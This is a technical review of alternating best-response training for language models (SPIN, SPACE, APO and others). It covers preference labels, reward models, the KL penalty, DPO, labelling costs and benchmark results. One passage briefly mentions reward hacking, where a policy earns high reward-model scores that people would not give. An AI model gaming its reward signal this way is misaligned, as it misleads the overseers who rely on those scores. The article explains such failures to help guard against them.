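# Alternating best-response training against frozen partners as a way to reduce human preference labelling

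## Human preference labels and the training that uses them

Alternating best-response training treats a language model as one player in a two-player game. The developer trains one player while the other's parameters stay fixed, then swaps the roles or replaces the fixed player with a newer model. Much of the interest in these methods comes from the cost of human preference labels. Developers who tune a chat model to human preferences usually pay people to compare its answers, and pay again once the model has changed enough to make the old comparisons unreliable. A game between two models might supply part of the training signal that these comparisons provide. How much it could supply depends on what the comparisons do in ordinary training.

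### Demonstrations and comparisons

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*, so the model can be treated as a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. After pretraining on web text, a model produces likely continuations of a text, which are often not what someone asking a question wants.

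The first correction uses *demonstrations*, which are prompts paired with answers that somebody wrote or chose as examples to imitate. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the probability of each demonstrated answer given its prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

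A *preference label* records a person's judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers stopped collecting demonstrations for their chat models at 27,540, because a check of 180 examples showed that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those written by annotators. They moved the annotation effort to preference labels.

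The labels come in slightly different forms. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, had to pick one, and marked on a four-step scale how much better it was. The InstructGPT labellers ranked several answers at once, and a ranking of four answers gives six pairwise labels.

### Reward models and preference models

Labels cover only the answers that people have seen. Training needs a function that can score the answers nobody has looked at, and the usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

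$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning.

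A *reward model* is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise the following loss over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one rejected:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below. Minimising the total loss means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable.

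Reward models fit human preferences only roughly, partly because the labels are noisy. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had rated one answer significantly better. Agreement fell to 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, on pairs where they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

A *preference model* in the narrower, pairwise sense takes both answers together and outputs the probability that the first one wins. Because it doesn't have to score each answer separately, it can represent circular preferences, which a reward model cannot. Suppose three people each rank three answers consistently, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the last as C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards reproduces this, since A's reward would have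 to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers have long disputed whether individuals hold circular preferences, but that a group can hold them even when every member is consistent. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the pairwise score is one answer's reward minus the other's, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) sets out.

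In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a pairwise model and a reward model from the same Llama 3 starting point on the same labels. On RewardBench, a public test of such models, the pairwise model scored 94.8% on reasoning against 87.8% for the reward model. The two were about level on ordinary chat (98.9% against 99.4%). Cyclic preferences seem unlikely to explain the reasoning gap, because maths and coding problems mostly have right answers. The comparison may simply be easier when a model processes both answers together.

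Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, expect circular preferences mainly among near ties, on subjective tasks, and where different groups of annotators disagree. They still used the Bradley-Terry model because it is simple and makes their results comparable with other open reward models. The choice matters more in a game between two policies, because when preferences are circular there may be no answer that beats all the others.

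### The KL penalty

Once they have a reward model, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People do no labelling during this step. The InstructGPT team ran it on 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

Left alone, this procedure finds answers that score well and read badly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model:

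$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is the *KL penalty*, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It takes the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under the reference, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's answers. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the policy more for drifting from the reference.

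This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives two possible answers to a prompt equally often, and one answer has a reward 1 point higher. The best policy gives that answer 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore turns a modest difference in reward into near certainty, which is fine if the rewards are accurate.

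A learned judge is often inaccurate on answers unlike those people labelled. Ye and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that the judge is accurate only near the policy whose answers trained it. Meta's team reported that the penalty reduced reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores from the reward model and low ones from people. The penalty also keeps some variety in the answers.

### Direct preference optimization

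Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute cheaply. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Substituting into the reward-model loss then leaves a loss on the policy itself:

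$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

- The first log ratio measures how far training has raised the chosen answer's probability above its level under the reference policy. Multiplied by $\beta$, it plays the part of that answer's reward.
- The second log ratio does the same for the rejected answer.
- $\beta$ is the same constant as in the KL penalty. There is no separate penalty term, because dividing by the frozen reference policy already builds the constraint in, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates.
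- $\sigma$ converts the difference into the Bradley-Terry probability of the label, and the negative logarithm makes an improbable label expensive.
- The average runs over labelled pairs and nothing else.

At the start the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and every pair contributes $\log 2$, or 0.693, to the loss. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of a chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets becomes 0.139 and the loss for that pair falls to 0.626. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. In the paper's experiments, a version without this weighting could badly damage the model.

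DPO makes training much simpler, but it doesn't reduce the need for human labels. It still starts with people comparing pairs of answers, preferably answers sampled from the reference policy.

### One round, and the next

*Iterative preference learning* repeats the whole procedure in rounds. In each round, the current policy gives two or more answers to each prompt in a batch, and annotators label the pairs. The developers then refit the reward model and train the policy against it, or apply DPO to the labels directly. The updated policy supplies the answers for the next round.

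A judge fitted to an earlier policy's answers becomes less reliable as training moves the policy toward different kinds of answers, a mismatch called sampling shift in this report. Developers buy fresh labels each round so that the judge is trained on the kind of answers it must score next.

Llama 2 is the best-documented historical example. Annotators delivered labels in weekly batches, and Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. By the end, Meta had collected 1,418,091 of its own comparisons, covering helpfulness and safety. According to *Llama 2*, reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly on a new distribution of answers, so the team gathered labels on the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning. The engineers also sampled answers from the previous model, which let them compare the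 two versions at no extra cost.

Repeated rounds of training did not improve every skill. Version 3, which learned only from answers sampled from version 2, got worse at writing rhyming verse. The team then mixed in the best answers from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, but published no figures.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described the same cycle but took most of their comparisons from supervised policies. In *TS-Align*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) called collecting new human labels for every update the standard practice and offered their method as an alternative.

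### The price of a label

Liu and colleagues report that an annotator took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label each pair, at an estimated cost of \$0.10 to \$0.70. Fewer than 20 people produced roughly 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. They could use search engines and language models to check facts and run code, and some were the paper's own authors working unpaid, so a commercial buyer might well pay more. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates the labour cost of a human-labelled sample at \$1.30 to \$1.55, based on the cost of an earlier data collection.

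Five rounds of 20,000 pairs each would require 100,000 labels, which would cost \$50,000 at \$0.50 a pair. The same labels would cost \$10,000 to \$70,000 at prices in the Skywork range, and \$130,000 to \$155,000 under the higher estimate. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost about \$709,000 at \$0.50 each, though Meta's actual spending may have differed.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. At the Skywork team's pace, 100,000 labels take 33 to 50 weeks, and a single round takes about 7 to 10. Removing one round from this programme saves \$10,000 and perhaps two months. Choosing better pairs to label also makes a budget go further. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) does this with a tournament scheme.

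The saving also depends on whether the game replaces human labels or labels from a language model. *Human or Synthetic?* estimates that a synthetic sample costs one to two cents, including the generation of the conversation. At that price the 100,000 pairs cost \$1,000 to \$2,000, so a game that avoids them saves little. But models match carefully verified human labels less often than people do. When Liu and colleagues had language models relabel such pairs, the models working alone matched the human label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. People working without a model's help matched it on 81% and 76%.

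## Training a best response to a frozen partner

Alternating best-response training runs in rounds, like iterative preference learning, but it scores the policy against the fixed player, called the frozen partner.

### The best response

Call the partner $\mu$. An answer's win probability against $\mu$ is the chance that it beats an answer the partner samples for the same prompt:

$$P(y \succ \mu \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

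A *best response* to $\mu$ is a policy with the highest average win probability:

$$\text{BR}(\mu) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ \mu \mid x)\big]$$

The policy's win probability against the frozen partner is averaged over the policy's own answers, so mixing in a weaker answer can only lower the average. An exact best response therefore always gives the answer with the highest win probability, or any of them if several tie.

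Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time, C to A 60% and C to B 70%. If the partner gives A 75% of the time and B otherwise, C has a win probability of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.625. Counting an answer against itself as 0.5, A's win probability is 0.575 and B's is 0.275, so the best response is to give C every time. If the partner instead gives B 75% of the time and A otherwise, A's win probability rises to 0.725 and C's only to 0.675. The best response is then A, even though people prefer C to either alternative.

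These preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the answer with the highest reward has the best chance against every opposing answer, so the exact best response is the same for every partner. A developer whose judge is an ordinary reward model therefore can't change the exact best response by changing the partner. The partner affects only how far that response leads other answers, which matters once there is a KL penalty.

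With the penalty, the exact solution for rewards carries over, since it holds for any fixed score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \mu \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

For the partner that mostly gives A, a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalised best response gives C 61% of the time, A 37% and B 2%. With $\beta = 1$, it stays close to the reference, giving C 38%, A 36% and B 27%. Win probabilities range only from 0 to 1, so they need a smaller $\beta$ than rewards do to have the same effect.

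A policy that is an exact best response to itself is a Nash policy, because nothing beats it more than half the time.

### The training loop

No one can compute a best response over all possible answers, so developers approximate it in rounds:

1. Freeze one policy as the partner.
2. Sample the partner's answers to a batch of prompts, and usually the learner's too.
3. Score the results with a judge or a fixed rule, and train the learner on the scores.
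4. Copy the learner's parameters into the partner, or freeze the learner and train the other player.

Copying suits self-play, where both players are versions of one model. Swapping suits players with different jobs.

Freezing the partner gives the learner an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed target. If training instead updates both players on every batch, each player's score depends on a policy that is changing at the same time, so the same answer can score high at one step and low at the next.

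DPO also has a frozen model, the reference policy, but its loss doesn't reward the trained model for beating it. The reference policy's answers may appear in the labelled pairs, but the labels determine which answer wins. Iterative DPO is closer to training against a frozen partner because the answers are new each round, but a person or another judge still has to pick the winner of each pair. To save labels, best-response training needs a way to score answers without new human judgements.

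### How long to keep the partner frozen

Li, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *EviDARL*, trained two language-model agents to answer questions about sets of linked tables. The extractor writes a program that pulls the relevant records out of the tables, and the reader uses them to answer the question. The reader stays frozen while the extractor trains, and 70% of the extractor's maximum reward depends on whether the reader answers correctly. The two agents are teammates, and the score comes from reference answers instead of preferences. But a partner that changes during training creates the same moving-target problem as in a preference game.

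Li and colleagues argue that updating both agents at once would make training unstable. In their closest test of this, they switched the active agent after every training step. They compared this with longer turns and with a single pass, in which the extractor trained once and then the reader trained once. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for an 8-billion-parameter model, along with the score after supervised fine-tuning alone. An epoch covers all the training questions once, in about 66 steps.

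| Training schedule | Two-table questions | Three-table questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Single pass | 44.8% | 31.7% |
| Switch every step | 65.2% | 59.8% |
| Switch every half-epoch | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Switch every epoch | 70.6% | 61.8% |

On the 323-question test set, switching every epoch gave about 14 more correct answers than switching every step, and about three more than switching every half-epoch. Li and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary between training runs, so the ranking of the three alternating schedules is tentative. The step-by-step run also benefited from one full cycle of longer turns before the switching sped up.

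The single-pass result is odd, and too large to put down to chance. If that run started from the same fine-tuned models, reinforcement learning made the pair worse. On two-table questions, the extractor's programs ran successfully 97.7% of the time, more than under any other schedule, but only 45.8% of the evidence they produced was sufficient, compared with 62.1% before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues explain that the extractor could not respond to later improvements in the reader, but this would explain only why the pair failed to improve, not why it got worse. The extractor may have adapted to the quirks of a reader that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The order of training may also matter, since the alternating schedules started with the reader.

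The usual argument against long turns is that the learner adapts too closely to one partner. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) make this argument in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, where agents play Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, with one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. In one of their baselines, the two agents took turns learning, swapping every 20,000 time steps, or about 85 full episodes. They argue that if turns were much shorter, random differences in starting positions would dominate each update and bring back the moving-target problem. If turns were much longer, the learner would converge on its frozen partner's habits and forget how to deal with other behaviour. They recommend stopping at an approximate best response. These reasons come from earlier research, and the experiment did not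 compare different intervals.

Their other results do show that agents depended on the partners they trained with. Agents trained against pools of frozen partners, made by two standard methods, averaged 278 and 280 points with unfamiliar partners made the same way, but 243 and 233 with partners made by other methods. A third group, trained with partners that had human-like reaction delays, did better with other kinds of partner, but Simmons and colleagues caution that this group's own partners were the hardest to play with.

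The three-answer example shows how this could happen in a preference game. If the learner trains for a long time against the frozen partner that mostly gives B, it learns to give A every time. Any policy that gives C would then beat it 60% of the time. With the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reference policy as before, the learner would still give C 37% of the time. A penalty or a short turn therefore keeps the learner from relying too heavily on one partner's weaknesses, but it also weakens the learner's response to that partner.

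### SPIN: playing against the previous checkpoint

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The method starts with a supervised fine-tuned model and a set of demonstrations. In each round, the frozen partner is the previous checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at the end of the last round. The partner answers each demonstrated prompt, and the new model learns to favour the demonstration over the partner's answer. SPIN needs no judge because it always treats the demonstration as the better answer.

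Chen and colleagues derive the method from a game with two roles. The main player is a function $f(x,y)$ that should score demonstrations higher than the partner's answers. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)$, where $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ is the partner's answer. They chose this logistic loss because maximising the gap itself would let the scores of the partner's answers fall without limit.

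The opponent then has to produce answers that score well under $f$, with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the frozen checkpoint $\pi_t$. The solution has the same form as before:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$$

So far this looks like two models and two training steps. The trick is to restrict $f$ to functions of the form $\lambda \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is a language model. Putting that into the solution gives $\pi_\theta$ itself. Training the main player therefore also produces the next opponent, and the developer only has to copy the parameters. The combined loss is:

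$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the chosen answer, the partner's answer as the rejected one, and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The previous checkpoint is both the opponent, because it generates the rejected answers, and the reference policy, because its probabilities are the denominators in the loss. In ordinary DPO, the frozen model only has to be the reference policy.

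In each of $T$ rounds, the algorithm samples one answer per prompt from $\pi_t$, minimises the loss over the resulting pairs, and uses the trained model as $\pi_{t+1}$. The prompts and demonstrations stay the same throughout.

### Where SPIN's training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that a model which exactly matches the distribution of the demonstrations is a global minimum of the loss, for any $\lambda$. If the partner's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, no scoring function can separate the two on average, so the average gap is zero. Because the loss is convex, gaps scattered around zero give a higher average loss than gaps of exactly zero, so the model minimizes the loss by staying unchanged.

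The converse is that if the model does not match the demonstrations, some choice of $\lambda$ gives it room to improve. Together the two parts say that training stops only at a match. The theorem has several premises:

- The loss must be convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss qualifies.
- Some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the demonstration distribution exactly.
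- The averages run over the true distributions. In practice the developer has a finite set, often with one demonstration per prompt.
- "Stops" refers to the global minimum of the loss, which a real training run may not reach.

The theorem identifies the stopping point but doesn't prove that successive rounds get there. A companion result gives the exact update for the logistic loss, provided that the model can represent the result and training finds the global minimum:

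$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The demonstrations give them 70% and 30% of the time, and the current model gives them 40% and 60% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the current model's probabilities cancel out, and the new model matches the demonstrations at 70% and 30%. With $\lambda = 2$, each answer's new weight is the square root of the product of its probabilities under the current model and the demonstrations. The weights are 0.529 and 0.424, which rescale to about 55.5% and 44.5%. The next two rounds raise the first answer's probability to 63.0% and then 66.6%.

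Updates with $\lambda$ below 1 overshoot. At $\lambda = 0.1$, which Chen and colleagues used for most of their experiment, the exact update would give the first answer more than 99.99% of the time, and the next round would give the second answer almost every time. In this example, the exact updates converge only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. The real runs didn't behave this way, presumably because two epochs at a very low learning rate stop far short of the exact minimum. The experiment seems to have worked because it never computed the full best response to each checkpoint that the theory describes.

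### What SPIN achieved

The experiment used Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat collection. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues and trained for four rounds. From the second round on, they added the previous round's generated answers to the new ones, so each of these rounds used 100,000 pairs. They measured progress by averaging scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and arithmetic from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

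| Model | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 58.14 | |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | +2.66 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | +1.32 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | +0.85 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | +0.19 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | +0.89 |
| DPO alone, from the starting model | 61.31 | +3.17 |

The gains shrank towards zero, as expected from a model approaching a fixed target. More than three quarters of the total gain came from two tests. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 26.8% to 39.0%, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 43.7 to 54.9. Two of the other four scores fell slightly.

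SPIN improved the model using dialogues it had already been fine-tuned on, whereas another epoch of supervised fine-tuning on them lowered the average score to 57.23. Training for longer in the first round did not reach the second round's score, so the newer partner's answers seem to have helped. The whole programme took about 36 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, mostly for training.

From the second round on, SPIN beat a version of the same starting model that had gone through DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs. This is weak evidence about how many human labels SPIN could save, because humans supplied neither the preference judgements nor the demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the pairs, and SPIN's 50,000 demonstrations came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were generated by OpenAI's Turbo models. Chen and colleagues state where the dialogues came from, but they also describe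 their data as human-annotated.

Running DPO on the same 62,000 labelled pairs after SPIN's fourth round raised the average by a further 0.89 points and the TruthfulQA score by about 5, so the labels added something that SPIN had not supplied. None of the six tests measures which answers people prefer. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that a language model grades out of 10, SPIN's score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds.

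Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how much SPIN can improve a model. The limit exists because the loss always treats the demonstration as the better answer, so if the model writes something better, the loss still lowers its probability. By the time Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2, SPIN would have improved the model little, whereas annotators could still have labelled the better of two good answers.

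The paper's sample answers give some idea of what the model learned. For a question about which transport commuters use in Southampton, the demonstration began with a disclaimer about lacking current data. The starting model gave exact percentages that were probably made up. After one round, it gave a similar disclaimer and listed the options without figures. On a question about economic growth in Horsham, the model after three rounds opened with the demonstration's disclaimer and then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. The demonstration contained no figures, so the model had learned to give the disclaimer but perhaps not to be cautious about the figures that followed.

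### Why later rounds can make the model worse

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five rounds and found that its average score peaked in the third and then fell. Their paper, *SPACE*, proposes a different loss of the same name and compares it with SPIN on Zephyr-7B and on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model from which Zephyr was made. Both methods used 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat. The averages below cover ten tests, so they aren't comparable with the six-test averages above.

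| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| SPACE, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

Wang and colleagues blame SPIN's loss for depending only on the gap between two log ratios. If the partner's answer matches the demonstration exactly, the ratios cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the model's parameters are. Such a pair provides no training signal, and they argue that this lets the model drift once its answers become good.

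This explanation is only partly convincing because it applies only when the partner reproduces a demonstration word for word, which should be rare for all but very short answers. A partner that merely matches the demonstrations' *distribution* will usually write a different answer, and in that case SPIN's loss has its minimum at the unchanged model, as the earlier theorem says. But the gradient towards that minimum is small when the model is close to it. Each round also trains on only one demonstration and one generated answer per prompt. Random variation in those samples could move the model away from the match even if the loss on unlimited data would keep it there.

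Another weakness of a gap-based loss is that the gap can grow while both answers become less likely. If the demonstration's log ratio falls to −1 and the generated answer's falls to −3, the gap is 2, but the model is less likely to give the demonstrated answer than before. Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence for this weakness. In the first round of their SPIN run, the demonstrations' log ratios fell, and the gap widened only because the generated answers' log ratios fell faster.

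SPACE scores each answer separately. It borrows from noise-contrastive estimation, a technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real samples from artificial ones. Write $r_\theta(u) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(u \mid x)/\pi_t(u \mid x)\big)$ for the log ratio of an answer $u$. With one generated answer per demonstration, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y)\big) + \log\sigma\big(-r_\theta(y')\big)\big]$$

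The classifier uses $\sigma(r_\theta(u))$ as the probability that $u$ is a demonstration. The first term raises the log ratio of real demonstrations, and the second lowers that of generated answers. If the two answers are identical, the terms push the same log ratio in opposite directions and no longer cancel. Their sum is 1.386 at a log ratio of 0 and 1.627 at a log ratio of 1 or −1, so the loss keeps the log ratio close to 0.

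Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is minimised at the demonstration distribution, and that a model that already matches it does not change. In the two-answer example, SPACE moves the probabilities from 40% and 60% to 70% and 30% in one round, with no $\lambda$ to choose. Exact minimisation would finish in one round, so the later rounds in the experiment must be making up for incomplete training. In the first round on Mistral-7B, the log ratios of the demonstrations rose with SPACE, whereas they had fallen with SPIN.

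SPACE's benchmark advantage over SPIN depends considerably on the starting model. On Zephyr-7B, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning, SPACE led by only 0.2 points in the third round. Most of its final lead of 1.7 points came from SPIN's decline. A developer who stopped SPIN at its peak would have lost little, but would have needed a reliable way to detect the peak. On Mistral-7B, which had not had supervised fine-tuning, the third-round lead was 2.5 points. SPACE directly raises the probability of each demonstration, so it may have partly substituted for that missing training.

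The settings for SPIN's last rounds may also matter. Chen and colleagues cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the third and fourth rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 in the fourth, which limits how far the model can move. Their average still rose slightly in that round. A large $\lambda$ near the end may prevent some of the decline without a new loss.

On Mistral-7B, two rounds of SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations also beat supervised fine-tuning on 200,000. Wang and colleagues then tried generating three answers instead of one for each of the 50,000 demonstrations, which needs no extra human input but roughly doubled the training time per round, from 3.2 hours to 6.8. The extra answers raised the average score after the first round from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both versions scored 51.83.

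## Partners that score, write prompts or revise answers

In SPIN, both players are versions of one model, so training the learner also produces its next opponent. A partner can instead have a different job, such as scoring the policy's answers, revising them or writing its prompts. The developer then often has to train two models. How much human work this could save depends on the partner's job. A model that writes prompts spares people from writing them, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons that a judge needs.

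### A reward model as the opponent

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, set the policy against its own reward model. They wanted to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed, without buying new comparisons each round. Their method, APO, needs a set of *golden answers*, which are demonstrations under another name. The game is:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{gold}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

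$$\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) < \eta_1, \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_r) < \eta_2$$

The policy $\pi$ maximises its average reward. The reward model $r$ minimises the same expression by scoring the golden answers, drawn from $p_{\text{gold}}$, as far as possible above the policy's answers. The first constraint serves the same purpose as the usual KL penalty. The second keeps $Q_r$, the Bradley-Terry probabilities that follow from $r$, close to the human preference probabilities $P$. Cheng and colleagues estimate $P$ from preference labels they already have.

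APO truly alternates. Each player trains for one epoch while the other's parameters stay fixed:

1. Freeze the policy and sample its answers to the prompts that have golden answers. Train the reward model on the resulting pairs, with the golden answer as the winner of each.
2. Freeze the reward model and train the policy against it with any standard method, such as DPO on pairs that the reward model has ranked.

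In practice, the reward model's loss is the sum of two ordinary reward-model losses, where $y_s$ is the policy's sample and $\beta_2$ sets the weight of the human labels:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{gold}}) - r(x,y_s)\big)\big] - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The weak step is in the first term, where the method assumes, as SPIN does, that the golden answer always beats the sample, and nobody compares the two. Few of the resulting labels are wrong while the policy is much worse than whoever wrote the golden answers, but about half are wrong once the two are equally good. At that point, the reward model can still lower its loss by learning signs of authorship unrelated to quality, such as a favourite opening phrase.

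The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with 20,000 prompts for the reward model and another 66,000 for the policy. GPT-4 wrote most of the golden answers, because Cheng and colleagues could not afford human ones. OpenAI's content filter blocked about 5,000 of the requests, so the researchers used copies of a few stock refusals instead. These copies made up roughly a quarter of the golden answers, and a reward model can easily learn to recognise them. For another 1,700 prompts without a reply, the researchers used the answer annotators had preferred in the original dataset.

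The table shows how often each reward model agreed with human labels on the dataset's test pairs.

| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| 20,000 human-labelled pairs | 63.0% |
| Golden answers against samples, no human labels | 56.6% |
| Both, first round | 66.7% |
| Both, third round | 67.6% |
| All 86,000 human-labelled pairs | 72.3% |

Adding the golden answers closed just under half of the gap between training on 20,000 human labels and training on 86,000. That is a substantial gain, but it depended on keeping the old labels. Without them, agreement fell to 56.6%, and Cheng and colleagues judged that reward model too poor to train a policy. Telling GPT-4's answers from a weaker model's is evidently a different skill from predicting which of two answers people prefer.

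These figures are also poor evidence that the method achieves its main purpose. The test pairs come from the original dataset, so they don't show whether the reward model stayed accurate on the updated policy's answers. Most of the improvement came in the first round, before the policy had changed.

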